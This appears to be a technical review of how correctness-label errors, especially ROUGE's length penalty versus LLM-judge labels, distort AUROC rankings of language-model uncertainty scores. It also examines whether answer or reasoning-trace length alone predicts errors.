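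A larger test makes the wrong ranking more likely. In a small test, chance sometimes puts the useful score ahead of length. Assuming normally distributed scores, length has the higher AUROC in about 63 percent of tests with 100 questions, about 85 percent with 1,000 and more than 99 percent with 10,000. A tester who checked only for statistical significance would trust the wrong ranking most in the largest test.

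Amit and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about test size. For a balanced test with N answers, of which e have the wrong label, they find that random errors shift AUROC by e/N × |2A − 1| on average, and that errors placed where they do the most damage can shift it by up to 2e/N. Both shifts depend on the share of wrong labels. The maximum shift is no smaller for a poor score than for a good one. With 20 percent of labels wrong, as in the example, the maximum is 0.40, and the AUROC of length shifts by 0.24.

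### The parallel analysis and its remedies

Ielanskyi and colleagues divide label errors in nearly the same way, into random flips and flips that depend on the answer. For random flips with probability p, they find that the measured AUROC is (1 − 2p) × A + p, which is the formula for independent errors with P and N both equal to 1 − p. They state that this estimate is biased and does not approach the true value as the test set grows.

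The paper's formula for flips that depend on the answer is less reliable. It groups pairs of answers by whether each label is correct, and assigns 0.5 to pairs with exactly one wrong label, "by symmetry". This symmetry fails when flips depend on the score. In the example, every such pair contains a long right answer mislabelled as wrong and an answer correctly labelled right, which is usually short. The mislabelled answer is longer in 92 percent of these pairs, counting ties as half. Because the formula uses 0.5 instead of 0.92, it gives length an AUROC of 0.62 instead of 0.74 and misses half of the distortion. Simulations in the paper agree with the formula, as they would if the simulated flips did not depend on the score.

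Ielanskyi and colleagues also measured how much a favourable choice of labels can help a method. They counted how often each score reached the top three across their question-answering tests, both under the average of several LLM judges and under the labelling rule that suited that score best. Answer length rose from 31 to 56 percent, and perplexity from 13 to 44 percent.

Their main remedy for question answering is to use many judges. They vary the judge model, the prompt and the random sampling, compute a separate AUROC from each set of labels, and average the results. With one judge, the standard deviation of the estimate reached 0.04, as large as many differences between methods. Four judges roughly halved it, and using more than about ten made little further difference. Averaging makes a result depend less on any single judge, but it doesn't remove the error if all the judges mark long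 correct answers as wrong.

Averaging the judges' AUROCs also does not remove the bias towards 0.5. Suppose five judges each mislabel a random 20 percent of answers, in a test where half the answers are right. A score with a true AUROC of 0.80 then has a measured AUROC of about 0.68 with each judge, so the average is also 0.68. If the tester instead takes a majority vote on each answer and computes one AUROC, only about 6 percent of the labels are wrong and the measured AUROC is about 0.77. Real judges share some of their mistakes, so the gain would be smaller.

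Disagreement among judges also helps find faulty questions. Ielanskyi and colleagues inspected the 15 TriviaQA questions on which their judges disagreed most and found obvious problems in most of them. For example, one question was what kodkod, margay, oncilla and caracal are types of, and its reference answer was "(Wild) at".

A more thorough remedy is to choose tasks that a program can check exactly. Ielanskyi and colleagues use code that must pass unit tests and texts that must meet stated constraints. This removes errors of judgement from the labels, though length may still predict which answers are truly wrong. They also propose tests that need no correctness labels, which check whether an uncertainty score is higher for unanswerable questions and whether it rises as more words of a source text are shuffled. Length can matter in these tests too, since answer length was itself a very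 strong uncertainty score in the shuffling test.

The Elo rating, borrowed from chess, is used to combine results across models and datasets. Each pairing of a model and a dataset counts as a game between two scores, and the one with the higher AUROC wins. A lead of 400 points corresponds to odds of about ten to one of winning. The rating makes many results easier to read but does not correct for faulty labels. If label errors give length the higher AUROC in most games, length also gets the higher rating.

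Ilia and Aziz recommend checking the labeller within the test by having people label a small sample, then comparing the AUROCs and rankings that the human and automatic labels produce. Of the 67 papers they surveyed on uncertainty in language generation, 61 used automatic labels, and only 14 of those had compared the labels with human judgements.

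## Studies that keep the scores and replace the correctness labels

In theory, label errors that correlate with response length can change how uncertainty scores rank against each other. To test whether this happens in practice, researchers keep a model's answers and uncertainty scores fixed and replace only the correctness labels. Any change in AUROC then comes from the labels. Replacing the labels doesn't show which set is better, so in the two main studies, people also checked some of the answers.

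### Agreement with people

Santilli and colleagues tested four models with about 7 billion parameters (Falcon, Qwen2.5 and two versions of Mistral) on TriviaQA, NQ-Open, SQuAD and SimpleQA, another set of short factual questions. They computed eight uncertainty scores: negative sequence probability, perplexity, mean token entropy, naive entropy, semantic entropy with and without length normalization, and two probes (small classifiers on the model's hidden states). They used the number of tokens and the number of characters as length-only baselines.

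They then labelled the same answers with seven rules, some of them at several thresholds. ROUGE-1, ROUGE-L and SQuAD F1 count shared words. BERTScore and SentenceBERT compare numerical representations of the texts. The other two use a language model as the judge. AlignScore is a small model trained to check whether two texts agree, and Qwen2.5 72B is given a written prompt.

For the human check, four people judged each of 450 answers from Qwen2.5 7B, 150 from each question set except SQuAD. They decided only whether an answer meant the same as the reference, and were told to ignore their own knowledge. Cohen's kappa measures agreement beyond chance, where 1 is full agreement and 0 is chance level. The table gives the range of kappa over the four annotators and the rank correlation between answer length and the label "wrong" in the wider test.

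| Labelling rule | Threshold | Kappa with annotators | Correlation of "wrong" with length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another annotator | – | 0.83–0.86 | – |
| AlignScore | 0.5 | 0.82–0.87 | 0.1 |
| Prompted LLM judge | – | 0.80–0.85 | 0.0 |
| ROUGE-L recall | 1.0 | 0.71–0.75 | 0.0 |
| SentenceBERT | 0.4 | 0.47–0.50 | 0.5 |
| ROUGE-L F1 | 0.1 | 0.45–0.47 | 0.7 |
| ROUGE-L F1 | 0.3 | 0.20–0.21 | 0.6 |
| SQuAD F1 | 0.3 | 0.17–0.21 | 0.6 |
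| BERTScore | 0.8 | 0.13–0.16 | 0.7 |
| ROUGE-L F1 | 0.5 | 0.00 | 0.5 |
| SentenceBERT | 0.9 | 0.00 | 0.4 |

The three rules that best match human judgments are also the three whose labels barely depend on length. ROUGE-L F1 at 0.5, the threshold in four of the earlier protocols, matches human judgments no better than chance. The prompt called for complete sentences and the reference answers are short, so this rule gives nearly every answer the same label.

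No single F1 threshold works for both datasets. On TriviaQA, kappa is 0.41 to 0.47 at a threshold of 0.1 and below 0.10 at 0.3. On SimpleQA, it is 0.10 to 0.13 at 0.1 and 0.38 to 0.48 at 0.3.

ROUGE-L recall differs from F1 only in ignoring the answer's length. It still has the other flaws of word matching, such as rejecting synonyms, but its kappa is above 0.7, while F1 reaches 0.47 at the best of the three thresholds. The length penalty therefore seems to cause much of the disagreement between F1 and people on these answers.

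All the human-checked answers come from one model, and the prompted judge belongs to the same Qwen family, so it might grade that model's phrasing leniently. AlignScore is not part of that family and agrees with people just as well, so the shared family probably does not explain the result. The instruction to ignore outside knowledge is a separate limitation, because both the people and the judges count an answer as correct when it matches a faulty reference.

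### How the new labels change the ranking

Santilli and colleagues also report rank correlations among the scores, answer length and the labels. They give −0.9 for length and negative sequence probability, although that score rises with length by construction. The printed signs therefore seem to be for confidence rather than uncertainty. The table below reverses them, so a positive number means that higher uncertainty goes with longer answers or with the label "wrong".

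| Uncertainty score | With length | With "wrong", ROUGE-L F1 at 0.3 | With "wrong", LLM judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of tokens | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.0 |
| Negative sequence probability | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Probe trained on ROUGE-L labels | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Naive entropy | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.0 |
| Semantic entropy, length-normalized | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Probe trained on judge labels | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
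| Semantic entropy, not normalized | −0.1 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| Mean token entropy | −0.1 | −0.1 | 0.2 |
| Perplexity | −0.3 | −0.2 | 0.2 |

Under ROUGE-L labels, the ranking of the scores exactly follows their correlation with length, but under judge labels it does not. Perplexity tends to be lower for answers that ROUGE-L marks wrong and higher for those that the judge marks wrong.

The two probes come close to a controlled experiment because they are the same kind of classifier, trained on the same hidden states with different labels. The probe trained on ROUGE-L labels has a correlation of 0.7 with length, and the one trained on judge labels has none. Faulty labels can therefore distort a learned score during training as well as in the test. The paper's figures describe the ROUGE-L training labels as F1, but its appendix describes them as recall. F1 fits the result better, since training on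 recall labels would be unlikely to make the probe pick up length.

The judge-trained probe has an advantage under judge labels because the same Qwen judge labelled its training data. But its correlation of 0.3 under AlignScore is the highest of the eight, so this advantage is unlikely to explain all of its lead.

Length-normalized semantic entropy tracks response length more closely than the plain version does, even though dividing by length is meant to remove the length effect. Normalization changes the weights of the groups of answers, and how this affects the final entropy is hard to predict from the formula.

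The AUROCs, averaged over models and datasets, show the same reordering. The two length baselines perform about as well as the established scores under most word-overlap and embedding labels, but rank last under LLM judges. Negative sequence probability, perplexity and the probes change rank the most. AlignScore, the prompted judge and ROUGE-L recall produce more stable rankings. Santilli and colleagues suggest that the length effect may explain why sequence probability ranked so high in the 2023 benchmark LM-Polygraph.

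This comparison contains no AUROC computed from the human labels, so the case for the judge's ranking is indirect. It rests on the judge's agreement with people and the weak correlation between its labels and length. Agreement alone is not enough, because Ilia and Aziz found that labellers with similar human agreement can rank scores differently. The weak correlation matters because it rules out the specific bias that leads ROUGE-L F1 to favour long-answer scores.

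### From ROUGE to judge labels

*The Illusion of Progress* makes a simpler change, replacing correctness labels based on a ROUGE-L F1 threshold of 0.3 with labels from GPT-4o-mini. Three of its scores use hidden states. Eigenscore measures how widely the states spread across several sampled answers. Effective rank, or eRank, estimates how many dimensions an answer's states occupy, and LogDet measures their spread within a single answer. The table gives AUROCs for prompts without example answers.

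| Score | Mistral, NQ-Open: ROUGE | Judge | Llama, NQ-Open: ROUGE | Judge | Llama, TriviaQA: ROUGE | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer length | 0.934 | 0.634 | 0.834 | 0.616 | 0.760 | 0.691 |
| eRank | 0.925 | 0.678 | 0.825 | 0.632 | 0.717 | 0.660 |
| Eigenscore | 0.873 | 0.669 | 0.816 | 0.686 | 0.752 | 0.734 |
| Perplexity | 0.852 | 0.584 | 0.709 | 0.700 | 0.733 | 0.789 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.836 | 0.729 | 0.778 | 0.742 | 0.769 | 0.832 |
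| Length-normalized entropy | 0.718 | 0.645 | 0.521 | 0.605 | 0.563 | 0.636 |
| LogDet | 0.628 | 0.508 | 0.511 | 0.515 | 0.604 | 0.509 |

For Mistral on NQ-Open, answer length ranks first of these seven scores under ROUGE and fifth under the judge, while semantic entropy rises from fifth to first. Under ROUGE, Eigenscore leads semantic entropy by 0.037 and eRank leads it by 0.089. Under the judge, Eigenscore trails it by 0.060 and eRank by 0.051. A researcher who used ROUGE here would have recommended eRank, even though counting words does slightly better under the same labels.

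The changes are smaller for Llama. On average over the three datasets, perplexity rises from 0.715 to 0.725 and semantic entropy from 0.751 to 0.760, while Eigenscore falls from 0.763 to 0.686, eRank from 0.765 to 0.638, and length from 0.790 to 0.643. ROUGE's labels are also closer to the judge's for Llama. On NQ-Open, ROUGE marks 24.2 percent of Llama's answers correct and the judge marks 43.2 percent, compared with 7.8 and 39.0 percent for Mistral.

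The paper's headline result is a performance drop of up to 45.9 percent. That maximum is for Mistral's perplexity on NQ-Open, and it comes from dividing the loss of 0.268 by the lower figure, 0.584. Dividing by the ROUGE figure, as is usual for a drop, gives 31 percent. The paper uses both methods, so the same fall in Llama's average eRank appears as 20.2 percent in one table and 16.7 percent in another, an inconsistency that absolute differences avoid.

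### Could ordinary label noise explain the falls?

If the judge's labels are correct, ROUGE's errors on Mistral's NQ-Open answers must be related to both semantic entropy and length. Independent errors would pull every AUROC towards 0.5. Given how many answers each labeller marks right, the factor P + N − 1 in the formula for independent errors can be at most 0.66. Semantic entropy should then have an AUROC of at most about 0.65 under ROUGE, and length at most 0.59, but their AUROCs are 0.84 and 0.93.

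Independent errors by the judge do not explain the results either. If ROUGE were right and the judge made such errors, each score would keep the same fraction of its margin over 0.5 when the labels change. But semantic entropy keeps 68 percent of its margin and length only 31 percent.

On TriviaQA, Llama's results look more like ordinary noise. The factor is at most 0.70, so under ROUGE we would expect an AUROC of at most 0.73 for semantic entropy and 0.70 for perplexity. The measured values are only slightly higher, at 0.77 and 0.73. For these two scores, replacing ROUGE mostly removes noise, which raises the AUROC. Length is still well above its expected maximum, at 0.76 compared with 0.63.

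The calculation assumes that one labeller is perfect, although neither is. It still shows that the drop in a score's AUROC when judge labels replace ROUGE labels is a poor measure of length bias by itself. Better labels raise the AUROC of a useful score, but they also lower it by removing any undeserved credit for length. When both effects are present, they partly cancel, so a score whose AUROC barely changes may have had a substantial length advantage.

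### Which direction counts as uncertain

An AUROC below 0.5 means that a score ranks answers in the wrong direction. The main AUROC tables of *The Illusion of Progress* contain no value below 0.5 for either prompt type, although twelve of the 108 results without example answers lie between 0.500 and 0.520. If each score had kept the same direction in every test, some near-chance results should have fallen below 0.5. The paper does not state how the direction was chosen. The pattern suggests that the direction was reversed whenever a result fell below 0.5, perhaps separately for each set of labels.

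The eRank results support this reading. The paper proposes that a low eRank signals an error, but eRank rises with length in Mistral's answers (correlation 0.80), and ROUGE marks long answers wrong. The eRank AUROC of 0.925 under ROUGE is therefore hard to explain unless a high eRank was counted as the sign of error.

Perplexity has the same problem. Mistral's perplexity falls with length (correlation −0.42), so the long answers that ROUGE marks wrong should tend to have low perplexity. Perplexity would then score well below 0.5 in its normal direction, and the published 0.852 is probably a reversed 0.148. Under judge labels, the normal direction might give either 0.584 or 0.416. Perplexity would have improved in both cases when the labels changed, so the 45.9 percent may not be a loss of performance. The sign change that Santilli and colleagues found for perplexity fits this explanation.

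The paper's precision-recall results add a further hint. They measure what share of the answers a score flags are wrong, averaged over all possible cut-offs. Under ROUGE, 92 percent of Mistral's answers on NQ-Open count as wrong, so even the worst possible ranking would get about 0.78. Perplexity gets 0.664, which is possible only if the calculation treated right answers as the ones to find.

These precision-recall figures also fall more than the AUROCs when the labels change, which the paper presents as a larger discrepancy. Much of the drop comes from a lower baseline. An uninformative score gets a precision-recall figure roughly equal to the share of wrong answers, which is 0.92 under ROUGE and 0.61 under the judge. Its figure would fall by about 0.31, more than the 0.23 drop for semantic entropy.

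The doubt about direction matters much less for length, Eigenscore and semantic entropy. All three are higher for Mistral's longer answers and need no reversal to do well under ROUGE. Their figures are the safest evidence in the table, and they show Eigenscore and semantic entropy swapping ranks.

### The 200 human-checked answers

*The Illusion of Progress* had three people label 200 of Mistral's NQ-Open answers to justify its use of the judge. The labelers were unpaid friends and acquaintances of the researchers, and they agreed well with one another (kappa 0.80). In finding wrong answers, the judge had a precision of 0.736 and ROUGE had 0.401, while both had a recall of 0.957. Agreement with the human labels was 0.723 for the judge and 0.142 for ROUGE.

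If those last two figures are kappas, all the published results fit one set of counts:

| | Flagged by the judge | Flagged by ROUGE |
|---|---|---|
| 70 wrong answers | 67 | 67 |
| 130 right answers | 24 | 100 |

ROUGE mislabels 103 of 200 answers, and the judge mislabels 27. The researchers deliberately selected answers on which the two labellers disagreed, which makes ROUGE look worse than it would in a random sample. These figures are therefore not error rates for the whole test.

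It is unclear how strongly the sample was selected for disputed cases. The main text describes a balanced representation of disputed cases, while the appendix describes a collection of disputed cases only. The appendix cannot be literally correct, because if the labellers had disagreed on every answer, exactly one of them would have flagged each wrong answer, but both caught 67 of the 70. The counts are consistent with between 76 and 130 disputed answers.

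The study still supports choosing the judge over ROUGE where the two disagree. It is weaker evidence of the judge's accuracy on the remaining answers, and it doesn't break the results down by length. That breakdown matters because 24 of the judge's 27 mistakes are right answers marked wrong, which is also how ROUGE errs.

### Errors other than length

Replacing ROUGE with a judge also corrects labeling errors unrelated to response length. One example in *The Illusion of Progress* asks for an element shown on a topographic map. Mistral or Llama answered "Elevation", but the reference answer is "Relief", and ROUGE marks the one-word answer wrong because the words differ. The paper calls length penalties the most frequent type of ROUGE error, but it does not recompute the AUROCs with only those errors corrected.

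This limits what a change in AUROC can show. For length used as a score, the fall from 0.934 to 0.634 must come from a change in how the labels relate to length. For eRank or Eigenscore, label errors unrelated to length may also contribute. Santilli and colleagues give a plausible mechanism, in which rare words in an answer can raise its uncertainty score and also reduce its overlap with the reference. A score affected in this way would have a lower AUROC under judge labels even if all answers were equally long.

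Replacing ROUGE with another automatic measure may not help. *The Illusion of Progress* tested how well BLEU, BERTScore and two trained consistency checkers, SummaC and UniEval, separate the answers that the judge marks right from those it marks wrong. Without example answers in the prompt, ROUGE did better than all four, with an AUROC of 0.878 for Llama and 0.825 for Mistral. ROUGE is therefore quite informative about correctness when used as a graded measure. Much of the problem seems to come from applying one threshold to answers of very different lengths.

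### Do judges have a length bias of their own?

Santilli and colleagues recommend LLM judges where possible, but these judges have biases too. Ielanskyi and colleagues point out that the 2023 paper that introduced LLM judges described some of them. A well-known one is a bias toward the longer of two open-ended replies.

The preference for long answers may not carry over to factual questions with a reference answer, where the judge checks a single answer against the reference. If it does carry over, its effect would be the opposite of ROUGE's. In the earlier example of 1,000 answers, where length has a true AUROC of 0.50, the AUROC of length falls to 0.45 if a judge accepts 20 percent of the wrong long answers and makes no other mistakes. Scores that rise with length would then look worse than they are, and the judge's errors would cause part of the drop from ROUGE to judge labels. A judge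 that preferred short answers would produce a bias in the same direction as ROUGE's, but weaker.

Santilli and colleagues provide direct but limited evidence on short answers. They plotted labels against length for answers on which all four annotators agreed, and saw no dependence on length for either the prompted judge or AlignScore. The plots cover 150 answers of up to about 250 characters, all from one model, so they do not show whether length affects a judge's labels when answers run to several paragraphs.

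For GPT-4o-mini in the other study, a length bias remains possible. If length had no true relation to error in the 200 human-checked answers, and the 24 right answers rejected by the judge were the 24 longest, length would have an AUROC of about 0.70 from the judge's mistakes alone. That is higher than its 0.634 on the full NQ-Open test. This case is extreme, and the sample contains too many disputed answers to be typical, but the published results do not exclude a milder bias.

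Length does not always rank last when judges decide which answers are correct. In the tests by Ielanskyi and colleagues, length reached the top three 31 percent of the time, compared with 13 percent for plain semantic entropy, 38 percent for the negative log-probability of a single greedily chosen answer, and 56 percent for length-normalized semantic entropy, the highest share. Length may therefore have ranked last in the study by Santilli and colleagues partly because their prompt asked for one complete sentence, which left less room for length to vary with the model's knowledge.

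Santilli and colleagues acknowledge most of these concerns. They note that a judge's reliability depends on the model and the prompt, and that its mistakes may be related to an uncertainty score if the same model produces both. They reply that judges make few mistakes, which limits their effect. They also advise checking a judge against human labels before using it on a new task.

The reply is reasonable, but a low error rate is only a partial defence. A kappa of 0.82 corresponds to about 9 percent disagreement when right and wrong answers are equally common. Under the worst-case bound of Amit and colleagues, that many errors could shift an AUROC by 0.18, which is more than most gaps between methods. People disagree about as often, so judge errors don't account for all of this disagreement. A useful human check would sample short and long answers separately and report, for each group, how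 many right answers the judge rejects and how many wrong ones it accepts.

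## Length by itself as a predictor of errors

Answer length looks like an excellent uncertainty score when correctness is labeled with ROUGE-L F1, because the formula marks long answers wrong. A fairer test needs labels that don't penalize length, such as those from an accurate LLM judge or a program that compares only the final number. Length still predicts errors under such labels, weakly for short factual answers and often strongly for worked mathematics.

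### Short factual questions

*The Illusion of Progress* tests three length-only baselines against judge labels: the length of the labelled answer, the mean length of the ten sampled answers, and the standard deviation of those ten lengths. The AUROCs below are averages over the three question sets, using prompts with five example answers.

| Score | Correlation with length, Llama | Correlation with length, Mistral | AUROC, Llama | AUROC, Mistral |
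|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.436 | 0.631 | 0.773 | 0.732 |
| Perplexity | 0.841 | −0.423 | 0.784 | 0.635 |
| Length-normalized entropy | 0.305 | −0.753 | 0.759 | 0.659 |
| Eigenscore | 0.826 | 0.894 | 0.747 | 0.694 |
| eRank | 0.763 | 0.803 | 0.678 | 0.697 |
| LogDet | −0.185 | 0.311 | 0.648 | 0.641 |
| Answer length | – | – | 0.671 | 0.693 |
| Mean length of samples | – | – | 0.721 | 0.713 |
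| Standard deviation of lengths | – | – | 0.751 | 0.610 |

For Mistral, answer length in tokens predicts errors as well as Eigenscore and eRank do, and better than perplexity. Only semantic entropy clearly beats it, by 0.039, and that lead is half as large when the comparison uses the mean length of the same ten samples. The established scores do better against length for Llama, where four of the six beat it by at least 0.07. Perplexity, which needs only one answer, beats it by 0.113.

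The standard deviation of lengths predicts errors well for Llama and badly for Mistral. It is a crude test of agreement, since samples that give different answers will often differ in length too. It also requires ten samples, so the usual argument that length needs no extra computation does not apply to it.

The paper suggests two reasons why wrong answers run longer. A model may add context to keep a false answer coherent, and an early mistake may lead to further ones. For Llama, refusals may be another reason. Answers that the judge labels as refusals count as errors, and they are usually a sentence long, while right answers are a word or two. On NQ-Open, Llama refused 692 of 3,610 questions, which is about 27 percent of its errors. If every refusal was longer than every right answer, length had an AUROC of only about 0.57 among the remaining answers, compared with the reported 0.686. Refusals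 can't explain Mistral's result, because it refused only 117 questions and the same assumption lowers its AUROC only from 0.664 to 0.65.

### Chest X-ray answers

Length looks like a much stronger predictor of errors in a medical test. Wang and Li (2026), in *HalluCXR*, gave 856 chest X-rays to six models that read images, among them GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Flash. They asked each model for three answers per X-ray: an open description, a differential diagnosis, and a judgment of whether one named finding was present. A program searched the 15,408 answers for twelve findings and marked an answer wrong if it invented or omitted any. These labels agreed well with 250 human annotations (F1 0.959).

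Wrong answers averaged 1,297 characters, and error-free answers averaged 402. A logistic model with length as its only input reached an AUROC of 0.843. Adding the model's stated confidence, the type of question and the complexity of the X-ray raised this only to 0.858. Wang and Li conclude that length captures most of the predictable risk. They also report an AUROC of 0.782 for raw length over all models. A logistic model with one input ranks answers in the same order as that input, so the two length-only figures should match on the same data. Wang and Li do not explain the difference.

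Another explanation for the small gain from the extra inputs is that length already indicates the type of question. The five models that write free text made errors in 96.5 to 98.8 percent of their differential diagnoses but in 20.8 to 65.0 percent of their answers about a named finding, which were also far shorter. If a score depends only on whether the question named a finding, its AUROC follows from the published error rates, by the same arithmetic as for answers of two lengths.

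| Model | AUROC of length | AUROC of question type alone |
|---|---|---|
| InternVL2 | 0.908 | 0.90 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.898 | 0.91 |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 0.881 | 0.85 |

These are the study's three highest results for length, and predicting errors from the question type gives nearly the same results. A hospital would already know the question type without measuring response length.

Within a single question type, length predicts errors with an AUROC of 0.789 for differential diagnoses, 0.645 for open descriptions and 0.449, slightly worse than chance, for questions about a named finding. The 0.789 may mostly reflect which model answered rather than length itself. BiomedCLIP, which only lists matching findings, averages 128 characters, while the other models average about 1,400 or more, and it supplies about two thirds of the error-free diagnoses. If the calculation pools the six models, a score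 that only separated BiomedCLIP from the other five would have an AUROC of about 0.77.

The labels also follow an any-error rule, which adds to the effect in longer answers.

### Trace length in reasoning models

The strongest evidence that length alone predicts errors comes from reasoning models, which write out a long trace of intermediate steps before they answer. Devic and colleagues studied six such models built on Qwen2.5, four with 32 billion parameters and two with 7 billion. They asked the models 1,000 questions from each of ten datasets, used an LLM to judge the answers, and compared trace length with verbalized confidence, the confidence a model states when asked.

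On average, trace length and verbalized confidence were within two or three hundredths of each other in AUROC. For OpenThinker2, one of the larger models, trace length had an average AUROC of 0.728, ranging from 0.616 on SuperGPQA (graduate-level questions) to 0.810 on TriviaQA. Trace length needs no special prompt and no access to probabilities. It also complements verbalized confidence. When Devic and colleagues rescaled the two signals and summed them, the sum gave the best result in 110 of 120 comparisons involving the larger models.

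Response length predicted errors only weakly in the original Qwen2.5 models. Althoubi gives the range as 0.56 to 0.60 before reasoning training and 0.62 to 0.79 after it. Reasoning training here means further training on worked traces, or reinforcement learning that rewards correct answers.

The reinforcement-learning method itself may contribute to the link between length and errors. GRPO, a common choice, divides each answer's reward or penalty by the answer's length, so a wrong answer is penalized less if it is long. Devic and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model with GRPO and with a variant that omits the division. The average AUROC of length rose from 0.558 to 0.585 with GRPO and to 0.591 with the variant. The increase therefore doesn't depend on the division, though it is small in this experiment. About two thirds of the variant's gain comes from two sets of short factual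 questions, TriviaQA and NonambigQA.

Their preferred explanation involves "forking" tokens, such as "maybe" and "wait", where the model's next-token distribution tends to have high entropy and the text could go several ways. A model that keeps reaching such points writes more. In OpenThinker2's traces, the number of forking tokens had an average AUROC of 0.738, slightly above length, and the best single word reached 0.724. The single-word figure is inflated because the researchers picked the word with the highest AUROC for each dataset.

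A long text contains more of almost every common word, so a strong correlation between forking tokens and length is weak evidence for the explanation. Althoubi tested this by counting hedging expressions in mathematics solutions by Qwen3 8B. The count had an AUROC of 0.807, which fell to 0.474 after a statistical correction for length. He calls hedge counts length in disguise. That description may be slightly too strong, because in another of his comparisons the AUROC fell from 0.815 to 0.611 when he divided the count by length, and 0.611 is still above chance. *Is Token Confidence Just Chain Length?* (Mallappa, 2026) also found somewhat more words of this kind per thousand tokens in wrong solutions than in right ones, 6.7 against 5.8 on competition mathematics and 7.7 against 6.9 on school problems.

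### Difficulty and the token limit

Models produce longer traces and make more errors on hard questions, so trace length might predict errors only because it reflects difficulty. Devic and colleagues grouped 10,000 mathematics questions by a difficulty rating from GPT-4o and found that length still predicted errors better than chance within each group. However, questions with the same rating can still differ in difficulty for a particular model.

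Mallappa ruled out question difficulty as an explanation by comparing solutions to the same question. A reasoning model with 1.5 billion parameters attempted each of 500 problems 16 times. Shorter solutions to the same problem were more often right, and length had an AUROC of 0.715 on MATH500, a set of competition problems, and 0.636 on GSM8K. These figures are imprecise because they are based only on the problems for which the model gave both right and wrong answers, 31 in MATH500 and 96 in GSM8K.

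The setting also excluded solutions that hit the limit of 8,192 tokens. Without this exclusion, a solution cut off at the limit would be labeled wrong for lack of an answer and would also have the longest trace in the test. A token limit therefore penalizes length even when the grader checks only the final number. Althoubi argues that exact-match grading leaves no way for length to affect the labels, but his four reasoning models hit their limit in 7.9 to 11.4 percent of attempts on AIME, a hard mathematics competition. If those attempts all counted as wrong, they make up between a third and nearly half of the errors there. On MATH-500 the share is only about a tenth, so his results on that set are more reliable.

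*Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models* (David, 2025) takes the difficulty explanation further. David trained a simple classifier on the hidden states of two 8-billion-parameter models, and it predicted the eventual outcome with an AUROC of 0.84 after only four tokens of reasoning. He concludes that long traces mostly come from hard questions, not from wandering solutions. On this reading, length is a late and indirect sign of information the hidden states already encode.

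David's comparison with length is less informative. The number of tokens written so far, combined with entropy, reached at most 0.59, but this number is nearly the same for every trace eight tokens into generation. David also stopped generation at 512 tokens, and 566 of 1,500 solutions reached that limit. If unfinished solutions counted as wrong, the classifier may partly have predicted which solutions would be long.

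### Whether reasoning training creates the link

Althoubi disputes the claim that length is informative because of reasoning training. He tested eight models, including two Qwen3 models with their reasoning mode switched on and off. On MATH-500, length had a mean AUROC of 0.872 for the reasoning models and 0.878 for the others. Gemma-3 27B, which he describes as having had no reasoning training, had the highest value, 0.929. He had predicted that reasoning would strengthen the link, and he reports that the prediction failed.

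He attributes the disagreement to answer format. In his tests, the AUROC of length was 0.757 to 0.965 when the model had to work out a number. When it only had to pick an option, length varied less with difficulty and its AUROC was 0.521 to 0.798. This explains why his figures are higher, but format can't fully explain the disagreement. TriviaQA is open-ended, and the AUROC of length there rose from 0.538 to 0.683 when Devic and colleagues trained the same model with the GRPO variant.

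Both studies are consistent with the explanation that length can help predict errors when a model writes out its working. Models do this for competition mathematics with or without reasoning training. For a trivia question, a model without reasoning training just states a name. Reasoning training adds a trace whose length can vary with doubt. Neither study tested this explanation directly.

The link is weaker or absent on other tasks. In *U-Space*, the median wrong trace was 1.33 to 4.79 times as long as the median right trace across the four benchmarks, but the lengths of right and wrong traces overlapped heavily. In *Can Large Language Models Infer Causal Relationships from Real-World Text?* (2025), correlations between trace length and quality were below 0.2, and most models did slightly better with longer traces. Claude Opus 4.5 had an F1 of 0.50 on its shortest quarter of traces and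 0.58 on its longest. Extra length may help there because finding every causal relation in a text takes thoroughness. *SELFDOUBT*, which proposes a rival signal based on hedging and self-checking, describes trace length as inconsistent across models.

### What a high correlation leaves open

Eigenscore and eRank correlate strongly with response length, and *The Illusion of Progress* takes this as a sign that they may mainly detect length. That may be right, but a correlation cannot establish it.

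A score can vary mostly with length and still get all of its information about correctness from something else. Suppose length is unrelated to correctness and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and a score equals length plus 0.62 for wrong answers and length minus 0.62 for right ones. With equal numbers of right and wrong answers, the score's correlation with length is 0.85, about the same as Eigenscore's. Yet the score has an AUROC of 0.81 while length has 0.50, and subtracting length from the score separates right from wrong answers perfectly.

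For Llama, perplexity has a correlation of 0.841 with length, but its AUROC is 0.784, compared with 0.671 for length alone. If the correlation also holds for the answers with example prompts, perplexity must contain information that length does not. Eigenscore has nearly the same correlation with length for Llama, but its AUROC exceeds that of length by less. For Mistral, Eigenscore's AUROC is no higher than that of length.

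A score that correlates only moderately with length can still lose most or all of its predictive power after a correction for length. Mallappa examined DeepConf, a method that averages the model's confidence over a sliding window of 2,048 tokens and scores a solution by its lowest window. On MATH500, the absolute rank correlation between the score and length was only 0.53, well below that of Llama's perplexity. Correcting for length reduced the score's AUROC from 0.585 to 0.486, no better than chance. On GSM8K, the AUROC fell from 0.625 to 0.520.

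Confidence has more chances to dip in a longer solution, so its minimum tends to be lower. Within single solutions to MATH500 problems, the score fell by 0.74 as the text grew from 2,048 to 6,144 tokens. Shuffling the tokens' confidence values reduced the fall to 0.15, because it breaks up the slow drifts that averaging does not remove.

Another score still carried some information after the correction. Rapid fluctuations in confidence were slightly more common in wrong solutions, and a classifier trained on such patterns kept an AUROC of 0.601 on GSM8K, but only 0.509 on MATH500. Adding a simple measure of these fluctuations to length did not predict errors better than length alone.

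### Using length and claiming more than length

One view is that an uncertainty score may use length, because length is informative and takes little compute to measure. Devic and colleagues recommend trace length as a practical confidence measure, and Wang and Li propose sending long X-ray answers to a person for review. The within-problem results support this view because they show that length can predict errors even when difficulty is constant and the labels do not penalize length.

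Althoubi's call for a length-only baseline rests on the opposing view, that a method claiming to measure uncertainty must outperform length. Devic and colleagues largely agree on the practice, since they propose trace length as a standard baseline for reasoning models. The baseline should use as much computation as the method, so a score computed from ten samples should be compared with the mean and spread of ten lengths as well as the length of one answer.

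Beating length is an imperfect test of an uncertainty score. Two signals with the same AUROC can make different mistakes, so a score that only ties with length may still improve on it when the two are combined, as verbalized confidence did. The relevant result for a user who already has the length is how much the score improves on predictions from length alone.

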